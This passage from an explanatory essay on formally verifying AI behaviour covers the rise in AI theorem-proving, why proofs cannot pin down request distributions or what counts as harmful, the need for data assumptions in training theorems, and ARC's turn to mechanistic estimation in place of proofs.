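In early 2025, Ammann was optimistic partly because AI systems were getting better at proving theorems. The best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI agents have since written whole libraries, such as the one by Wei and colleagues. A critic Ammann quotes had predicted that better provers would help little with the hardest steps, modeling and specification.

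Even an AI system that could effortlessly prove every provable statement would not settle the chatbot claim by itself. The theorem about clean tests was already easy. A complete definition of a language model and its sampling loop in Lean would become easy to produce too, although people would still have to read it. But proofs can't establish the distribution of next month's requests or what counts as harmful. Ammann expects AI to help here as well, by drafting models and finding surprising cases that a specification permits. For the dosing device, such an assistant might point out that the specification permits a network that never gives any medicine, but a person would then have to decide how much medicine is enough.

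The hard part of developing a theory of training is finding a statement that is both true and useful. Gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every parity function, so a theorem that training succeeds has to assume something about the data that excludes such cases but still includes ordinary text. None of the convergence theorems in earlier sections contains such an assumption. AI may help to find one, as Kim and colleagues used it to discover both a new gradient method and the proof that it converges. But they could tell the AI exactly which quantity to improve, and nobody has defined such a quantity for harmful behavior.

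Even if proofs took no effort to find, they might also be too long to check. Brute force was possible for the largest-number task because it has only about 17 million inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ requests of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up, there might be no short proof for even a better prover to find.

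ARC therefore looks for good estimates instead of proofs. It wants to calculate a network's average behavior from its weights more accurately than sampling does for the same amount of computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) achieves this for wide networks with random weights, without running the network. Trained networks are much harder, because training gives the weights a structure that the estimate has to take into account. In *AlgZoo* (January 2026), ARC wrote that matching the accuracy of sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.
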